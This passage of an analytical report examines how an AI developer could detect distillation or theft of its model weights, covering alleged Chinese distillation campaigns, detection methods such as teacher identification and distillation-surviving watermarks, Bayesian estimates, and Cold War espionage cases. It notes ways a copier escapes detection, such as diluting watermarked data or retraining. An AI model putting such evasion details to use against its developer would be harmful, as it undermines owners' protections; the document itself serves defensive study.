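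Alibaba's alleged total comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a single account would look ordinary. Anthropic says it recognised the February campaigns from the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

These records are good evidence that somebody was collecting Claude's answers in bulk, but weaker evidence of who it was and how much they collected. Anthropic described the records without publishing them, and much of the traffic came through proxy services that resell access. Lawfare reports that the customers of such services include professors, students, developers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation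 with unrelated requests. A count of exchanges may therefore include some that had nothing to do with the accused company.

In April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. These allowed foreign companies to release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also said the models did not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. If so, a rival that matches the original on every task, including those nobody would bother to distil, is better explained by stolen weights than by distillation. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

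In their joint advisory of September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the four companies Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and shortened their development times. They also wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered them.

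The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models starting in mid-2025, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

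The companies are accused of training on American models' answers, not of copying their weights. An American developer can check some of the accused companies' models for copied weights, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 are open-weight and can be compared directly with its own. But finding no match would not rule out that a company had privately used stolen weights to generate training data for the model it released.

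MiniMax's behaviour is some evidence that it did not have stolen weights. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company with a private copy would have had little reason to do so. Still, a Chinese intelligence service could have had the weights without sharing them with MiniMax.

### Finding the teacher from the student

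When the account records are incomplete, the developer can look for signs of distillation in the rival's model. Researchers usually call the original model the "teacher" and the model trained on its answers the "student". None of the tests that follow can show by resemblance alone whether the student's developer got the answers from a public service or from a stolen copy of the teacher.

A simple approach is to check how well the student predicts each possible teacher's answers. It fails because some teachers write text that almost any model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, solve this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each answer they calculate

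f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_R is the earlier version's average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token) and ℓ_S is the student's. If an answer has an average surprise of 1.20 for the earlier version and 0.95 for the student, f is 0.25. The likeliest teacher is the one whose answers became most predictable between the two versions.

They tested this on 19 small "student" models that they had trained on the answers of three teacher models. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time, even though the test questions differed from the training questions. Without the comparison to the earlier version, predictability picked the right teacher for only 29 per cent of one teacher's students and for none of the other teachers' students. In a separate trial, the signal appeared after just 32 training examples. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1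 out of ten candidates for each of seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on R1's answers.

It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the student's teacher, because one of them always ranks first. Rawat and colleagues look at how far the first candidate is ahead of the second. A threshold chosen on their own students gave the right answer in 65 of 76 cases with those students, but in only 15 of 28 cases with the public models. When they chose it using other students of R1, the second figure rose to 26 of 28. When they left one teacher out of the calibration, accuracy fell to 46 of 76, and the method wrongly identified a model as the teacher in 5 of the 19 cases where they had removed the true teacher from the list. A developer could reduce this problem by distilling its own model into a few small ones and setting the threshold on those.

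The method needs the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student, so it works best on open-weight models. It also needs the reasoning that the teacher writes before its final answer. The method never identified R1 as the teacher when it was given only R1's final answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' full reasoning, but a distiller who saw only summaries will have trained on different text.

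Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose training details are known only to their developers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched DeepSeek-R1 best, which is consistent with the release dates. Alibaba released a preview of QwQ in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the full QwQ-32B followed in March. R1 seemed closest to OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview.

A second test on R1 used o1's tendency to write unusual characters. Models known to have trained on o1's answers scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while R1 scored 0.937. R1's score is nearly 13 times the highest known case, which makes it hard to interpret. It may be so high partly because the researchers used a much older model as R1's earlier version. They describe these findings as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work.

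*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar test for image models. The test creates artificial inputs from the student's weights, then compares the student's outputs with those of each possible teacher. The paper does not test the method on language models.

### Habits in the use of tools

An AI agent can often complete a task in several ways, and its unnecessary steps can show which model's habits it learned. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 150 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It treated a tool as compulsory for a task if every successful model used it, then compared models by the optional tools they chose, the order of their steps and how they reused earlier results. In one exchange request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2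 both started with an unnecessary lookup of the customer by email, but GPT-5 did not.

The reasoning version of Kimi-K2 scored 82.7 per cent for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher than any other company's model and almost as high as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, at 83.0 per cent. This fits Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot had targeted Claude's use of tools. But the scores fall within a narrow range. The least similar model scored 71.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which nobody has accused of distilling Claude, scored 79.5 per cent, about three points below Kimi-K2.

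A controlled experiment by Yang and colleagues gives better support. They trained a Qwen model on 200 examples of Claude at work. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A general measure that did not separate optional from compulsory steps rose by about the same amount for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment shows that a student model can pick up its teacher's habits, but it used only one student and one teacher, so it does not show how often the first measure would wrongly suggest that this had happened.

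### Watermarks that survive distillation

A developer can get stronger evidence by watermarking its answers. When several tokens would do, the software that generates the text uses a secret key to influence which one it picks, and readers don't notice. Anthropic watermarks text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026). Chang and colleagues found that training a student model on watermarked text pushes its weights slightly in a direction specific to the key. They call the region where the student ends up a "watermark basin".

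To look for this effect without seeing the weights, the examiner collects the student's answers, along with the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. A small, unrelated model then serves as a measuring instrument. For each set of answers, the examiner calculates how that model's weights would have to change to make the answers more probable, and removes the changes that ordinary models have in common. What is left of the student's change should point the same way as the real key's. The p-value is

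p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000,

so the smallest possible value is 0.001, when the real key beats every decoy.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models of 24 designs, all trained on one teacher model's mathematical reasoning. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, their new test detected 79 per cent of the students with the easiest watermark setting and 45 per cent with the hardest. An older test detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent, respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had learned little mathematics.

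A rival could still escape detection. The test did no better than chance with the hardest setting when at most 10 per cent of the training examples carried the watermark. Even with the easiest setting, further training on ordinary reasoning text almost hid the signal. The examiner also has to ask about the right subject, because questions about code revealed very little when the student models had been trained on mathematics.

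This watermark could help to show whether a rival distilled its model from the public service or from stolen weights run privately. The software that generates the answers adds the watermark, so a thief who runs the weights with ordinary software gets unmarked answers, and a student model trained on those answers would not pick up the watermark. Detecting it in a rival's model therefore points to training on answers from the developer's service. A few watermarked answers that the rival happened to collect from the web would probably not be enough for detection, given the results with 10 per cent.

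A miss is harder to interpret. We would expect one if the teacher was private, but a rival that mixed the answers with plenty of other data would also produce one.

### What shared starting weights add

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through seemingly unrelated text, but apparently only when the two share their starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained an ordinary copy of the model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls about 12 per cent of the time before the training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

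They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A thief might train a stolen old version of a model on answers from the newest version's public service. The two models would share an origin, so the stolen one might acquire quirks of the newest version that the answers do not openly contain. An ordinary distiller's model, which starts from different weights, should not acquire them. The developer would rarely know what text a rival had trained on, so it could not easily show that the rival's model had picked up a quirk that was not openly in that text. Such a quirk would still be a reason to seek access to the rival's weights, because a white-box test of them could give a clearer answer.

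### How much a resemblance should change the estimate

Suppose a developer learns of a rival's new model and, before testing it, gives each explanation the probability in the second column below. The developer then finds that the two models behave very similarly. The third column gives the chance of such similarity under each explanation. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of strong similarity | Product | Probability after the test |
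|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights reused | 2% | 0.9 | 0.018 | 3.7% |
| Stolen weights as a private teacher | 2% | 0.8 | 0.016 | 3.3% |
| Distillation through the public service | 46% | 0.8 | 0.368 | 74.8% |
| Leaked recipe or hired staff | 20% | 0.3 | 0.060 | 12.2% |
| Independent work on shared data | 30% | 0.1 | 0.030 | 6.1% |

The products add up to 0.492, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The probability of theft is (0.018 + 0.016) / 0.492, so it rises only from 4 to about 7 per cent. A strong similarity is eight or nine times as likely after a theft as after independent work, but distillation explains it almost equally well and was far more probable to begin with. The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, so a rival that both stole weights and distilled the model belongs in one of the theft rows.

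Evidence that distinguishes theft from distillation can change the estimate more. Suppose the developer's service had watermarked every answer, and a test that detects 45 per cent of distilled models came back negative. The product for distillation would fall from 0.368 to 0.202, and the probability of theft would rise to about 10 per cent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a rival that took precautions would often avoid detection.

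The probability of theft rises much more if the rival's model resembles one that the developer never released, because distillation through the public service can't explain that resemblance. If the other explanations keep the same relative probabilities, the probability of theft rises from 7 per cent to 27 per cent.

If the rival publishes its weights and a reliable white-box test finds no match, the developer can rule out reused weights. The probability of theft then falls only slightly, from 4 per cent to about 3.4 per cent (0.016 / 0.474). The remaining probability comes entirely from the possibility that the rival ran the stolen weights privately and trained its own model on their outputs.

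## How did past thefts of secret technology become known?

When a thief uses stolen technology only in private, the victim has little to examine. The best evidence is usually inside the thief's own organisation, so the victim needs somebody there to talk or a way to read its messages. Cold War archives show that governments often discovered thefts of weapons and industrial technology this way, and that it usually took them years.

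### Atomic spies in decoded cables

During the Second World War, Soviet agents got inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. The FBI was badly placed to stop them. According to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a history with documents from the NSA and CIA, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover allegedly learned of the project only in the spring of 1943, from an American Communist official whom his agents were watching.

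The first clear warning came in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk for Soviet military intelligence, defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with messages that identified Soviet agents. He told the Canadian authorities that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. A few weeks later Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had worked for the Soviet secret service (later called the KGB), gave the FBI the names of spies in several government departments and the White House. Her information produced many leads but no espionage prosecutions, because courts did not accept evidence from wiretaps and the FBI never caught the suspects handing over secrets. Neither defector led investigators to the men who had spied at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project laboratory that built the atomic bombs.

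Old telegrams revealed past thefts of secret technology. The US Army had been collecting coded Soviet telegrams since 1939, and in February 1943 it began to study them in a secret programme later called Venona. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) explains that a clerk looked up each word in a codebook, which gave a number, and then added a random number from a pad that only the sender and the recipient had. Nobody can break this system if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet factory that produced the pads had issued some pages twice.

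When two messages use the same page, an analyst can cancel out the random numbers that hide them. If two clerks encode words as 4,120 and 2,075, and both add 3,311 from the same page, they send 7,431 and 5,386. An analyst who subtracts one from the other gets 2,045, which is also the difference between the two original code numbers. The analyst can then start working out which words would produce that difference.

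The work was still very slow. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a cable from two years earlier that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. In September 1949, around the time of the first Soviet atomic test, the FBI identified one of the agents in the cables as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, partly because a cable quoted a paper he had written. Fuchs confessed after British officers questioned him, and his information led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led it to David Greenglass, a soldier who had worked at Los Alamos. By July 1950 the FBI had also arrested Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

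The cables also exposed Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos whose recruitment the KGB had reported to Moscow in 1944. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. Benson and Warner think this was probably because a trial would have revealed the codebreaking. The public learned about Hall only when the NSA and CIA began to release the decrypts in 1995. By then, former KGB officers had published memoirs about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus", whose description did not fit Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, conclude that Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect him.

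Even after analysts broke the KGB's cipher, they could read only some of its messages, and agents who appeared mainly in the unreadable ones stayed hidden. NSA reports that analysts could read 49 per cent of the messages sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They could read 1.5 per cent of the messages sent from Washington in 1945.

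### Oscar Seborer

The codebreakers missed a fourth spy at Los Alamos. Oscar Seborer was an army technician with some training in electrical engineering who worked at the laboratory from 1944 to 1946 and helped monitor the first atomic explosion. After the war, security officials investigated him and his brother Stuart because of their links to Communists, but found no hint of espionage. In July 1951 the brothers sailed to Europe with Stuart's wife and her mother. The four disappeared the following year, and nobody in the US government knew why.

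The FBI got its first clue in November 1954 through Jack Childs, a Communist it had recruited as an informant. Childs travelled to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who handled sensitive work for the party, and overheard a Canadian Communist ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer". Over the next year, Childs got Needleman to say more. In November 1955 Needleman wrote Oscar's name on a piece of paper, added that Oscar had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

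The FBI then had to investigate discreetly, because questions about the Seborers would probably get back to Needleman, who might realise that Childs had talked. Childs and his brother Morris were the bureau's best sources on the American Communist Party, and Morris later met regularly with the Soviet leadership. To protect them, the FBI used a letter from a worried relative, who had asked the State Department in 1952 what had happened to the travellers, as a pretext for its enquiries. Needleman heard about the enquiries and seems to have believed the explanation. The main suspects were out of reach in any case, and the FBI never publicly accused them.

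Notes from the KGB's archives, made public in 2009, mentioned a Los Alamos source with the code name "Godsend" but did not give his real name. In 2011, the FBI released tens of thousands of pages, a few dozen of which contained Seborer's story. Klehr and Haynes connected the two sets of records and identified Seborer as Godsend in 2019, four years after he had died in Moscow.

They could not establish what Seborer gave away. A KGB message from 1947 said that his group had hardly been used, but the Soviet Union awarded him a medal in 1964, and he may have passed material to military intelligence before the KGB took the group over. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) cites the laboratory's own documents to dispute suggestions that he was the most damaging of the four. Needleman's remark about "the formula" is therefore good evidence that he was a spy but does not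 reliably show what he stole.

### A copied bomber over Moscow

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber became known in a very different way. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. The United States knew the Soviets had the aircraft, but not that Soviet engineers were taking one apart to build their own version, later called the Tu-4.

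On August 3, 1947, three bombers that looked like B-29s flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers could assume these were the three missing aircraft. Then a fourth plane appeared, a passenger version of the same design, which made it clear that Soviet factories had copied the bomber.

The Soviet government deliberately revealed its copied bomber, because a bomber deters an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists. A government that uses a stolen model to analyse documents or find software flaws has no similar reason to reveal it. The developer also can't detect the theft by counting copies of its model, because it has no way of knowing how many are running.

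### Vetrov's 4,000 documents

In 1970 the Soviet Union set up Directorate T, a KGB unit that collected Western science and technology. Its field officers, known as Line X, joined trade and scientific delegations to the United States. One visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that about a third of the 100 members of one agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers.

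Weiss, a National Security Council staff member, was one of a few officials who suspected an organised campaign in the 1970s. When they asked for intelligence work on it, colleagues replied that there was no evidence of a grand design, no sources, and no official requirement to look. The lack of sources and of any requirement to look helps to explain why there was so little evidence. Under President Carter, the CIA did begin to report on diverted computers, but it still saw only part of the campaign.

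In 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan that French intelligence had a source in the KGB. The source, Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French called "Farewell", was an engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He had volunteered to spy for ideological reasons and had photographed about 4,000 documents. The documents identified more than 200 Line X officers, contained over 100 leads to people whom Line X had recruited, and showed that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection targets. They also listed technology that Moscow still wanted.

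In January 1982 Weiss proposed supplying the Soviet Union with faulty versions of items on those lists. The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI did so, with help from American companies. According to Weiss, defective computer chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines got into a gas pipeline. He calls the operation a great success that nobody detected, but he is not a neutral judge because it was his idea. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Vetrov killed a KGB colleague in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

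### The walk-in and the W-88

In 1995 a Chinese national approached the CIA outside China as a walk-in, someone who volunteers information, and handed over a collection of documents. Chinese nuclear tests in the early 1990s had already made American analysts suspicious. One document was a secret Chinese paper from 1988 with design information on the W-88, a compact American warhead carried by submarine missiles, and technical information on five other warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report for Congress last updated in 2006, describes suspicions that the W-88 data had leaked between 1984 and 1988.

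According to a committee of the House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox, the walk-in turned out to have been directed by Chinese intelligence. China may have shown the United States what it had obtained to make its nuclear deterrent more credible, to start a damaging hunt for spies, or simply by mistake. Since the paper contained real American secrets, it was good evidence of a leak even if Chinese intelligence had arranged the delivery. But it did not show who had leaked them or how much more China had.

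The Department of Energy gave the FBI an inaccurate account of what its own weapons experts had concluded, which led agents to overlook other possible suspects and places. They concentrated on the Los Alamos laboratory and on one scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but never with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. By then the FBI had widened its search to the Defense Department and its contractors.

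Experts also disagreed about the damage. The US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's weapons programme. They also said that China had used public information and its own research, and that they did not know whether it had obtained any blueprints. The Cox committee said that stolen information had brought China's knowledge of warhead design level with America's. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in a critique from Stanford University, replied that nobody could tell how much China owed to stolen secrets, published work or its own designers. The intelligence agencies' assessment seems the most careful, but it does not settle how much China gained from theft. An AI developer would face the same problem with a rival model that might be the product of theft, distillation or independent work.

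### Why the evidence came from the thief's side, and came late

The delay in the table is the time from the theft until the victim's government first received solid evidence of it. Vaguer suspicions are not counted. Most of the theft dates are approximate.

| What was taken | When | What exposed it | Delay | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project secrets in general | 1942 to 1945 | Gouzenko's defection | Up to 3 years | 1946 |
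| Bomb research, by Fuchs | 1944 to 1946 | Decoded cables | 3 to 5 years | 1950 |
| Bomb research, by Hall | From 1944 | Decoded cables | About 5 years | 1995 |
| Bomb information, by Seborer | 1944 to 1946 | An informant in the Communist Party | 8 to 11 years | 2019 |
| The design of the B-29 | From 1944 | A Soviet air show | About 3 years | 1947 |
| Western industrial and military technology | From 1970 | Vetrov's documents | 11 years | By 1985 |
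| W-88 warhead data (suspected) | 1984 to 1988 | A walk-in | 7 to 11 years | 1999 |

Victims mostly looked for spies by investigating their own staff and records, which held little evidence of the thefts. Fuchs and Hall had permission to see the secrets they passed on. The loyalty investigators asked the Seborers about their politics and friends but learned nothing about what Oscar had done at Los Alamos.

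An intelligence service has to put a lot in writing, including instructions to its officers on what to look for, code names for its agents, and experts' assessments of the material it receives. In April 1945, for example, Moscow told its New York office that Fuchs's information was "of great value". Vetrov could reveal so much because his job was to write and read such assessments. Anyone who gets into these files can learn about many thefts at once, including some the victims never suspected.

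But the victims had little control over when they found out. Gouzenko, Vetrov and the Chinese walk-in all came forward on their own. The codebreakers depended on a Soviet production error, and the FBI learned about Seborer because somebody needed help spelling his name. Investigators could make such luck more useful, for instance by storing cables that nobody could yet read.

The thief may also learn that somebody is reading its files, and may then be able to protect some of its agents. William Weisband, a linguist in the Army's codebreaking unit, was a Soviet agent, and Gardner recalled that Weisband watched him extract the list of atomic scientists from the cable. From autumn 1949 Kim Philby, a British liaison officer who was also spying for Moscow, regularly received translations of the cables. In October 1949 the KGB began to warn agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to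 flee.

### When a government knows and does not tell

A government that finds evidence that another state has stolen a developer's weights might not tell the developer. The CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000) describes a 1949 dispute over whether to tell even President Truman about the Venona decrypts. Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the codebreaking agency, wanted to share them with the president and the director of the CIA. General Carter Clarke "vehemently disagreed", and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke. Bradley said he would tell the president himself if the contents made it necessary.

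There is no firm evidence that Truman ever learned of Venona. In October 1950, the FBI sent his intelligence adviser a "carefully paraphrased" message identifying the former Treasury official Harry Dexter White as a Soviet spy. The CIA's historian thinks Truman probably never heard about the message. If he did, the paraphrase may have sounded like another of the accusations against White that Hoover had been sending since 1945. The CIA itself was not officially briefed on Venona until 1953. The KGB had learned of the programme from Weisband and Philby, and probably knew more about it than Truman did.

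It was reasonable for the FBI to protect Childs as a source. Exposing him over Seborer, who was already in Moscow, would have ended the FBI's access to the party leadership and achieved very little. Agencies can also keep quiet for other reasons. The plan to sabotage Line X worked only if the KGB kept stealing, so a company that closed a leak could have spoiled it. In the 1990s, prosecutors did not charge the physicist Peter Lee with espionage, partly because the US Navy did not want a public discussion of the radar work he had described to Chinese scientists.

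American policy on warning companies has become more open since then. In 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and to send them to those targets quickly. White House officials said that federal agents had told more than 3,000 American companies that year about intrusions into their systems. But the order also required agencies to consider the need to protect sources, methods and investigations. A 2015 directive required intelligence agencies to warn people about specific threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but it did not cover the theft of a company's technology.

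An agency is most likely to warn a developer when it can do so without revealing how it knows. If the FBI finds a developer's files on a server seized from hackers, it can call the developer. If its only source is one official in a foreign ministry, even a vague warning might be dangerous, because the developer's response could show the thief that somebody had talked. The September 2026 joint advisory on distillation is weak evidence of what the agencies would do with a secret learned from a spy, because American developers had already made many of the same accusations from their own records.

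### How far the comparison with model weights goes

Stealing model weights may involve far fewer people than the Soviet campaigns did, which would leave fewer potential defectors who could reveal the theft. Wartime atomic espionage needed agents, couriers, case officers and cipher clerks, and then scientists who could turn drawings into a bomb. A small team of hackers can copy a model, and a few engineers can run it.

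A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. If each person who knows about a theft has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, and they act independently, the chance that somebody reveals it within t years is

1 − 0.999^(n × t),

where n is the number of people who know. With 20 people over five years, the chance is about 10 per cent. With 500 people, it is about 92 per cent. The figure of 0.1 per cent is invented, and for the wartime codebreakers who read Enigma it would have been far too high. Still, the calculation gives a sense of how much riskier a national research programme would be for the thief than a single office.

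Models also become outdated much faster than weapons. In 2006, some 20 years after the suspected leak, the W-88 was still the newest warhead in the American arsenal, so evidence that arrived in 1995 was still useful. Free models now catch up with the best commercial ones within months. If evidence of a weight theft took five to eleven years to arrive, as it did in the Hall, Seborer, Line X and W-88 cases, the thief's lead would have disappeared long before.

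Digital thefts may be discovered sooner than that. The SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, and intelligence agencies no longer have to wait years, as Gardner did, to read what they intercept. But even 14 months is longer than the lead a single stolen model would probably give. A late discovery would be more useful if the thief still had access, because the developer could then protect its next model.

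Theft of model weights would be easier to prove than theft of a weapon design. Experts argued for years about what the Chinese paper on the W-88 showed, because physicists in two countries can arrive at similar designs. Models trained separately do not end up with the same weights, so a defector would need to bring out only a small part of the file. One million weights, stored in two bytes each, take up two megabytes, about as much as a photograph. If the thief had not rearranged the model, the developer could compare this sample with its own weights and be practically certain of a match. If the thief had rearranged it, an examiner might need the whole embedding table. For a model with 100,000 tokens and 10,000 numbers per token, that would be two gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

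A match would prove that the weights had left the developer, but not that the defector's government had taken them. The defector might have got the file from criminals, or might be acting on orders, as the W-88 walk-in apparently was. A match also would not show which employee or security flaw had made the theft possible, and Wen Ho Lee's case shows the danger of settling that question too early.

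An intelligence agency would also need the developer's help to make the comparison, unless it already had a copy of the original weights. It would have to tell at least a few of the developer's staff that somebody had offered it part of their model. If it told nobody in order to protect the defector, it might never find out whether the defector was right.

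## What does finding no evidence say about whether weights were stolen?

A developer that has heard nothing from a defector, an intelligence agency or its own alarms has some evidence that its weights weren't stolen, because it would have learned of some thefts by now. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer was to have learned of a theft by now if one had happened.

### How to update after silence

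The calculation uses two numbers. The prior, p, is the probability the developer would assign to a theft before considering whether any evidence has turned up. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the developer would have noticed a sign of a theft by now if one had happened.

Imagine 1,000 developers in the same position, each with a prior of 20 per cent. Thieves have copied the weights of 200 of them. If d is 30 per cent, 60 of the victims know about it and 140 do not. The 800 developers that nobody robbed have noticed nothing either. A developer with no evidence is therefore one of 940, of which 140 are victims, so its probability of theft is 140/940, or about 15 per cent. The general formula for this updated probability, called the posterior, is

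p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If d is 90 per cent, only 20 victims remain unaware, and the posterior falls to 20/820, or about 2.4 per cent.

| Prior | d = 10% | d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

A developer that is unsure about d can use its average value. If 10 per cent and 90 per cent seem equally likely, it should use 50 per cent. Finding no evidence then lowers a prior of 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

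The formula assumes no false alarms. Companies get false alerts all the time, so "noticed" has to mean that somebody investigated the signal and recognised a theft. By that standard, Google had not noticed a theft on December 9, 2023, although an alert had led it to question Linwei Ding the day before. An investigation can also wrongly conclude that there was a theft, but this changes the result very little. If that happened to 5 per cent of developers that had not been robbed, the posterior in the first example would be 15.6 per cent instead of 14.9.

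### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Finding no evidence of theft should lower a developer's estimate of the probability that its weights were stolen, so the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally. Suppose the developer's prior is 20 per cent and d, its chance of detecting a theft that happened, is 30 per cent. It then has a 6 per cent chance of discovering a theft, which would raise its estimate to 100 per cent. The estimates after discovering a theft and after finding nothing, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 20 per cent, so finding nothing lowers the estimate to 14.9 per cent.

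The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar argument in 2009. Finding no evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis if we would very probably have found some if the hypothesis were true. If we would probably have found none either way, the effect is so small that treating it as zero does little harm, which is why the maxim often seems right.

The maxim goes back at least to 1895, when a writer in a geology magazine attributed it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces in "innumerable localities" and geologists had found very few. The maxim and Bell's argument can both be sound, because a flood that covers a country leaves marks in many places, while an intruder who copies a file may leave none that last.

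*When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2025), an article listed on PhilPeople, defends using missing evidence even when nobody would expect to find much. It discusses geologists who have found no trace of certain rocks from before about a billion years ago and conclude that the Earth's plates were not moving at that time in the way that forms them. Their opponents must then explain why the rocks would not have formed or survived, and both sides learn from testing the explanations. A developer could learn in the same way by writing down a value for d, because it would have to ask which intrusions leave a record and how long the record lasts. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate by more than the formula allows.

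### Why d is low for the most capable thieves

A single value of d hides large differences in how likely the developer is to notice different thieves. Suppose the prior of 20 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance that a capable state stole the weights and a 5 per cent chance that an ordinary criminal or a careless employee did, and that the developer would notice 10 per cent of state thefts and 90 per cent of the others. The average d is 30 per cent, so if the developer finds no evidence, the posterior is again about 15 per cent. But the probability of an ordinary theft falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, while the probability of a state theft falls only from 15 to 14.4 per cent.

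Finding no evidence for a second year would then add little information. If the developer had the same chances of noticing an old theft in that year, the total probability of theft would fall only to 13.2 per cent. Wrongly applying the average chance of 30 per cent twice would give 10.9 per cent. Neither figure includes the chance of a new theft during the second year.

Capable attackers are hard to notice partly because they choose their route. Suppose there are ten routes for copying the weights, and the developer would notice 95 per cent of attempts on each of nine routes but only 5 per cent on the tenth. The average is 86 per cent, but that applies only to an attacker who picks at random. An attacker who has studied the developer's defences will take the tenth route. If the developer doesn't know this route exists, its estimate of d will be much too high.

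The different ways of discovering a theft also tend to fail together. Suppose a developer could discover one in five ways: its own alarms, a suspicious rival model, a mark planted in the stolen model, a defector, or a warning from an intelligence agency. If each had a 20 per cent chance of revealing a theft, independently of the others, at least one would reveal it 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But if a government steals the model and runs it only for a few of its own staff, there is no rival product to examine, no service on which to test for the mark, and fewer people who might defect.

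Suppose that 80 per cent of thieves are careful and each channel has a 5 per cent chance of exposing them, while the other 20 per cent are careless and each channel has an 80 per cent chance. Each channel still exposes 20 per cent of thieves on average, but together the channels expose only 38 per cent, because they tend to catch the same careless ones.

Time affects d in two opposite ways. Some evidence takes years to appear, as it did in the Cold War cases, so a defector is very unlikely to have already revealed a theft from last month. But the developer's own evidence disappears as it deletes old logs. If Google had kept only a year of records, it would have lost those covering the first seven of Ding's 19 months of uploads. The SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, so a company with one year of logs might not have been able to see how they got in.

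### What the known cases leave out

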